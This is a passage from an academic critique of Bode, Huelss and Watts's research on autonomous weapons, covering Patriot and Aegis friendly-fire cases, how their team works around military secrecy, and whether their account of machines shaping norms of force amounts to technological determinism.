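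This matters for Bode and Watts because accidents are evidence of bad outcomes as well as of weak control. Their cases show what can go wrong when people supervise machines, but not that people with more control would have shot down fewer friendly or civilian aircraft or stopped as many missiles. The case of the *Sides* is suggestive, but it involves only one ship and one captain.

Davidovic also supports Bode's view that human oversight can be an illusion even when there is enough time for it. Suppose testers keep distrusting a targeting program whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus. If the program turns out to be right, the developers may remove the distracting information, and the testers then accept its advice more often. The system becomes more accurate, but partly because its designers have made it easier for people to agree with it. Davidovic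 doubts that the person in such a system has meaningful control.

Because of this, Bode and Watts want international law to require the conditions under which an operator can really question the machine. Davidovic worries that such requirements will produce pretend control and draw attention away from other solutions. Davidovic also thinks control can take other forms, such as an Aegis commander deciding in advance how much autonomy to allow against each type of threat. Whether Bode's evidence shows a loss of control depends partly on whether such decisions count as control.

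### Do armed forces think this is appropriate?

Training is the most direct evidence of approval in the 2021 study. The British defence ministry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This suggests approval as well as habit, because instructors were teaching crews that this was the right way to do the job.

The American response to the failures is harder to interpret. The US Army called the Patriot's rate of friendly fire "unacceptable". New rules required crews to get specific authorisation from an Air Force authority before firing. According to Hawley, this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles leave so little time. Crews also got slightly longer training of much the same kind. Army researchers reviewed how to secure human control, but the training tests did not go as planned and led to no significant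 change. After the *Vincennes*, the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

Bode and Watts describe such responses as tactical changes that left the basic arrangement unchanged. That is fair, but the authorisation rule still fits their account poorly. It suggests that, at least for a time, commanders did not think a crew's quick approval was good enough, and that they accepted a real military disadvantage to add another human check.

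Governments have also stated their views publicly. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, report that the United States has presented Phalanx and Aegis at the UN talks in Geneva as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. This is direct evidence of approval, but it also means that the United States is arguing for a norm openly rather than making one silently.

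Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to allow meaningful human control, because they operate in fairly controlled environments, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. If that reasoning is typical, the norm is narrower than Bode and Watts suggest. Many people may accept a small human role when weapons shoot down missiles but not when they attack people, and evidence from air defence cannot show what people accept in the second case.

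### Working around secrecy

Armed forces keep most of the relevant practice secret. In April 2026 Bode described to Ruigrok how her team tries to study it despite this. They read manufacturers' press releases, technical brochures and interviews with company representatives. They compare military systems with similar civilian ones, which are often better documented in public sources. They also talk informally with diplomats and experts at UN meetings, and attend closed events under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They cannot observe military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China. Bode said she was surprised by how much the team could still learn, partly because major failures led more people to speak up.

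Checking a claim against several kinds of source, known as triangulation, can show that a system has an automatic mode, what its maker claims for it, and whether a government's statements match its conduct. Comparison with civilian technology can reveal likely technical weaknesses. But none of this shows how often crews use the automatic mode, or what happens to an operator who hesitates. The sources may not be independent, either. If a news report and a database both repeat the manufacturer's brochure, their agreement adds no evidence. And if people talk mainly because something has failed, researchers will know far more about failures than about routine use.

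The 2023 comparison of China, Russia and the United States illustrates both the value and the limits of this approach. Bode and colleagues rely mainly on official statements, policy papers, press reports and their own observation of the UN talks. They show that China's support for a ban is narrower than it sounds. In a 2018 paper, China defined the weapons in question by five features, including that nobody can stop them once started and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. Few weapons that a military would want to buy fit that description. Bode and colleagues also compare Russia's claims about precise, AI-assisted weapons with its conduct in Ukraine, including a missile strike on Vinnytsia in July 2022 that killed more than 20 civilians.

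These findings concern what governments say and how far to believe them, and the article contains much less about how crews operate weapons. For China, the team found limited information even on whether the armed forces were working on internal prohibitions. The article opens with the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that, according to a UN panel, may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer says an operator has to press a button before it can attack. Bode and colleagues, citing the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, accept that it is difficult to verify which mode the weapon was in. They cite the 2021 air defence study and Bode's later work for their claim that practice has already reduced human control, so the comparison does not independently support that claim.

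The secrecy problem applies to Bode's work, but no published critic seems to have raised it against her directly. Researchers on China have raised it about their own subject. According to a 2020 Brookings study of Chinese AI weapons, it is difficult to evaluate how sophisticated the new systems are. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* argues that documents like China's 2021 position paper at the CCW reveal little about how the Chinese military actually views the ethics of AI.

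The Patriot case is much better documented than the others because Hawley worked inside the US Army and published what he saw, and because official inquiries in two countries released findings. Bode and colleagues cite nothing comparable about Russian or Chinese crews, so a claim about what many states find acceptable depends heavily on how the US Army trained people to use one missile system.

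## Does the account give technology too much power?

Faster aircraft and missiles led to the automation of air defence, which one could read as a case of technological determinism. This is the view that technology develops by its own logic and causes social change that people can only adapt to. On this view, fast missiles and targeting software would by themselves produce a norm of weak human control, whatever diplomats or generals wanted.

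A weaker claim is that technology changes which choices seem available. A system that gives its operator ten seconds to approve a target makes careful checking very difficult, even if nobody meant to discourage it. But people still chose to build it that way, bought it and wrote the rules for using it. At the other extreme is the view that people make norms and technology is only a tool. Highley comes close to this view when he says that Aegis fights only as people have instructed it to. Of these views, only the claim that technology alone causes norms is deterministic.

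No published critic seems to have accused Bode or Huelss of technological determinism, though their own texts raise the question. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis 2025) brings together several scholars from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other. They include Lucy Suchman, whose ideas about machines Bode and Huelss rely on, and Bode also contributed a chapter. In their introduction, the editors argue that debates about autonomous weapons, including ethical ones, help to create those weapons. This suggests a subtler worry that scholars who keep describing autonomy as advancing may make it seem harder to stop, though the editors don't direct it at Bode or Huelss.

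### Where the texts sound deterministic

The 2018 article by Bode and Huelss opens with a 2011 passage in which the British defence ministry wondered whether the world had already begun an "incremental and involuntary journey" towards a Terminator-like reality. Bode and Huelss don't endorse this, but their own language is sometimes similar. They write that the weapons themselves "may shape norms", and that autonomy "evolves along a trajectory" that includes drones. They also say that autonomous weapon systems are gradually moving along a spectrum from simple reactive mechanisms towards human intelligence.

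Some of this is shorthand. When Bode and Huelss say that weapons shape norms, the surrounding argument is about people developing, testing and using them. "Trajectory" is harder to excuse, because it implies a direction without identifying who sets it. A drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if somebody pays for the work. Bode and Huelss do give reasons to pay for it, such as speed, cost and the fear of falling behind a rival, but that fear is a pressure from other states rather than from technology.

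Their talk of "non-human agency" is more ambitious. They ask what happens if weapons define standards that their programmers never intended, and they point to programs with millions of lines of code, whose parts can interact in ways no single programmer can predict. This shows that a machine can surprise its makers, but a surprising action would become a norm only if people started treating it as appropriate, and they could instead treat it as a fault and fix it.

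The draft opening of Bode and Huelss's 2022 book has the same mixture. They describe a "dialectical relationship between war and technology", which implies that each influences the other, and then call the weapons "game-changing technologies".

### Huelss's argument about machines

Huelss's *Norms are what machines make of them* (2020) goes furthest towards giving machines a part in making norms. The title plays on "Anarchy is what states make of it", replacing states with machines. In that 1992 article, the International Relations scholar Alexander Wendt argued that states' own interactions determine how hostile their relations are.

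Huelss starts from the idea, also found in his work with Bode, that what seems normal can shape what people think is right. A machine gives its operator a picture of the situation, including what is ordinary and what stands out, and the operator acts on it. With repetition, this becomes the accepted procedure and then a standard for when force is appropriate.

The theory behind this comes from lectures that Michel Foucault gave in 1977 and 1978. Foucault contrasted two ways of governing people. In "discipline", an authority starts with a model of correct behaviour and trains people to fit it. In the "apparatus of security", officials first measure what people actually do and then treat the statistical average as the norm, so the norm changes whenever the data change. The apparatus is a whole arrangement of people, equipment and techniques, and Huelss thinks of weapons as one part of it.

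Huelss's main example in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (2019) is SKYNET, an American surveillance programme that analysed data from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to find couriers for terrorist networks. The software calculated which patterns of movement were normal and flagged the exceptions. According to Huelss, it identified the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of travel and phone calls connected with his reporting. Huelss argues that such programmes replace the political question of when killing is justified with a calculation of who deviates from the average, so that the norm becomes what he calls a "flexible technical benchmark".

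Huelss takes from Suchman and Jutta Weber the idea that agency, the capacity to act, comes from a particular arrangement of people and machines and belongs to neither alone. The arrangement can still weaken the human part, because software turns doubt into a probability that the operator may have no other way to check. Huelss mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a computer warning of an American nuclear attack, relying on little more than a feeling that something was wrong.

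SKYNET shows how software can influence who comes under suspicion, but it is a poor example of a machine making a norm, because the argument uses "norm" in two senses. The average movements of phone users are a norm in the statistical sense. The idea that an unusual person deserves to be suspected or killed is a standard for American officials. No calculation of averages can produce that standard, so somebody had to decide that unusual travel counted against a person. Huelss notes that identifying targets by their movements does not automatically produce a kill list. He also quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, as saying "We kill people based on metadata", where "we" refers to people, not to the software.

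It would be more defensible to say that SKYNET made a new kind of suspicion practical, since nobody could follow 55 million people by hand, and that officials could then get used to relying on it. This is the claim about available choices, and it summarizes much of the article better than the title does. Huelss writes that machines have not yet replaced people as decision-makers. He also expects the military's need for predictable, explainable software to influence how much machine learning goes into weapons, whatever is technically feasible. But his conclusion that learning algorithms and similar technology will increasingly compromise human agency leaves much less room for people to decide otherwise.

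### What Bode and Huelss say about choice

Huelss made the plainest denial of determinism in 2019. He wrote that the availability of technology influences what becomes normal by creating "conditions of possibility" for certain actions, but "not in the sense of technological determination". Yet in the same article he warned that machines may increasingly create the norms on force as well as carry them out.

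Huelss's example is the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The authorities cleared the crew of wrongdoing because it had followed procedure, and Huelss infers that a norm of acceptable human control had emerged. If he is right, the people who cleared the crew did at least as much to establish that norm as the missile system did.

Bode has become more explicit about choice over time. In 2021 Bode and Watts wrote that giving weapons more autonomy is "neither as desirable nor as inevitable as is generally assumed". In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, Bode and Huelss say they care less about whether autonomy is novel than about how practices that compromise human control become accepted.

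Bode gives her fullest theoretical answer in a 2023 law-journal article on the use of force, where she defines technology as a "deeply political and social set of practices". She draws on Ursula Franklin, who counted organisation, procedures and even a mindset as parts of technology, and on Simon Frankel Pratt, who argued that practices using new technologies can change both the users and "the choices available to them". Bode thus rejects both technological determinism and the view that technologies are merely tools.

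Franklin's definition protects Bode from the charge of determinism but makes her claim less informative. If technology includes organisation and mindset, then saying that technology shapes norms is close to saying that organised human activity shapes norms. Few people would disagree with that, and it explains little about what the equipment itself contributes. Pratt's idea is more useful because a researcher can test it. Suppose two crews had the same training and orders, but one had ten seconds to decide and the other had five minutes. If both approved nearly every recommendation, the time limit would not explain their approvals.

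Bode and Huelss draw more on science and technology studies in their 2024 essay. They point out that much of what looks like machine agency is human work that has become invisible. Programmers set the parameters, and "ghost workers" label the training data. They also cite a survey by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, in which values such as performance and efficiency ranked well above the needs of society. The account needs this kind of evidence because it traces a value in the technology back to the people who put it there.

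But later the essay calls machines "de facto agents" that create, maintain or change norms. It also says that people and machines share agency, which can reconcile the two passages. Calling machines agents still seems unwise, because it risks hiding the programmer again.

In April 2026 Bode told Ruigrok that people too often present AI as following an inevitable trajectory. She said that policymakers and designers "make choices about technologies, and those choices have deep normative consequences". She added that many of the choices that matter for human control come at the design stage, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use. This is a sensible middle position, in which early decisions narrow later ones. It also fits poorly with the word "trajectory", which Bode still used for drones and AI weapons in her 2023 article.

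None of these statements was made in reply to a critic, but they show that Bode and Huelss are not determinists. They do not show that the theory can account for the choices Bode insists on, which would require it to explain what happens when armed forces could delegate more to a machine and decide not to.

### When armed forces hold back

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung developed in the 2000s and South Korea partly deployed in the Demilitarized Zone. It has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system, and it can reportedly find, select and shoot a person without human intervention. According to Huelss, though, it operates under human control. He uses it to illustrate a machine that can watch, judge and kill. He doesn't ask why its owners kept a person in charge, though that decision is the most interesting part of the case for this question.

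By contrast, the United States did use the Patriot in automatic mode, according to Bode and Watts. Bode and Huelss's distinction between procedural and fundamental norms could help to explain the difference. A ballistic missile leaves very little time, so automation is worth a lot to a Patriot crew, whereas someone walking towards a border post is slower and is also a human being. Efficiency would therefore be a weaker reason to automate the sentry gun, and the public standard against machines killing people would be a stronger reason not to. This explanation is reasonable but easy to produce after the fact, and neither author offers it. Bode and Huelss also say that it is uncertain how easily the gun could switch to an autonomous mode, so South Korea may have been holding back less than it seems.

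The cancelled American programmes are a similar case. In 2018 Bode and Huelss cited a 2007 report by Barry Watts, who found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms" in the US military. This answers the charge of determinism well, because an organisation's habits limited what it did with technology. But Bode and Huelss don't say which programmes the military cancelled for this reason and which it cancelled because they cost too much or did not work. They then write that current trajectories still point towards autonomous weapon systems.

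Nuclear weapons show that one technology can exist alongside opposing norms. In the 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss describe the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2021 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as sets of rules that collide. But no state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined the prohibition, so its members differ from the nuclear-armed states in what they possess as well as in their ideas. A stricter comparison would involve two armed forces that operate the same weapon under different rules.

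American policy comes closer to what is needed, because it changed within one country. Bode told Ruigrok that the United States was at first sceptical of regulating military AI, became more open to non-binding rules under the Biden administration, and has since turned back towards deregulation. The technology did not go back and forth, so it cannot explain these reversals by itself. But these were changes in official policy, which, according to Bode's own theory, do not necessarily change what crews do.

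Bode and Huelss do describe one way restraint can come about. If people in public talks draw attention to the harm a practice does, practitioners may rethink it, or new rules may force them to. This could explain a future treaty, but it doesn't fit the "cultural disinclination" very well, because that seems to have come from inside the military.

So the account can explain restraint, but it explains the growth of autonomy in much more detail. Bode and Huelss list the pressures towards autonomy one by one, mention that some norms push the other way, and expect the pressures to prove stronger. Military competition, more than technology, seems inevitable in their account. Their forecast may well be right, but to test it they would have to study a cancelled programme as closely as Bode and Watts studied the Patriot, and find out who stopped it and why.
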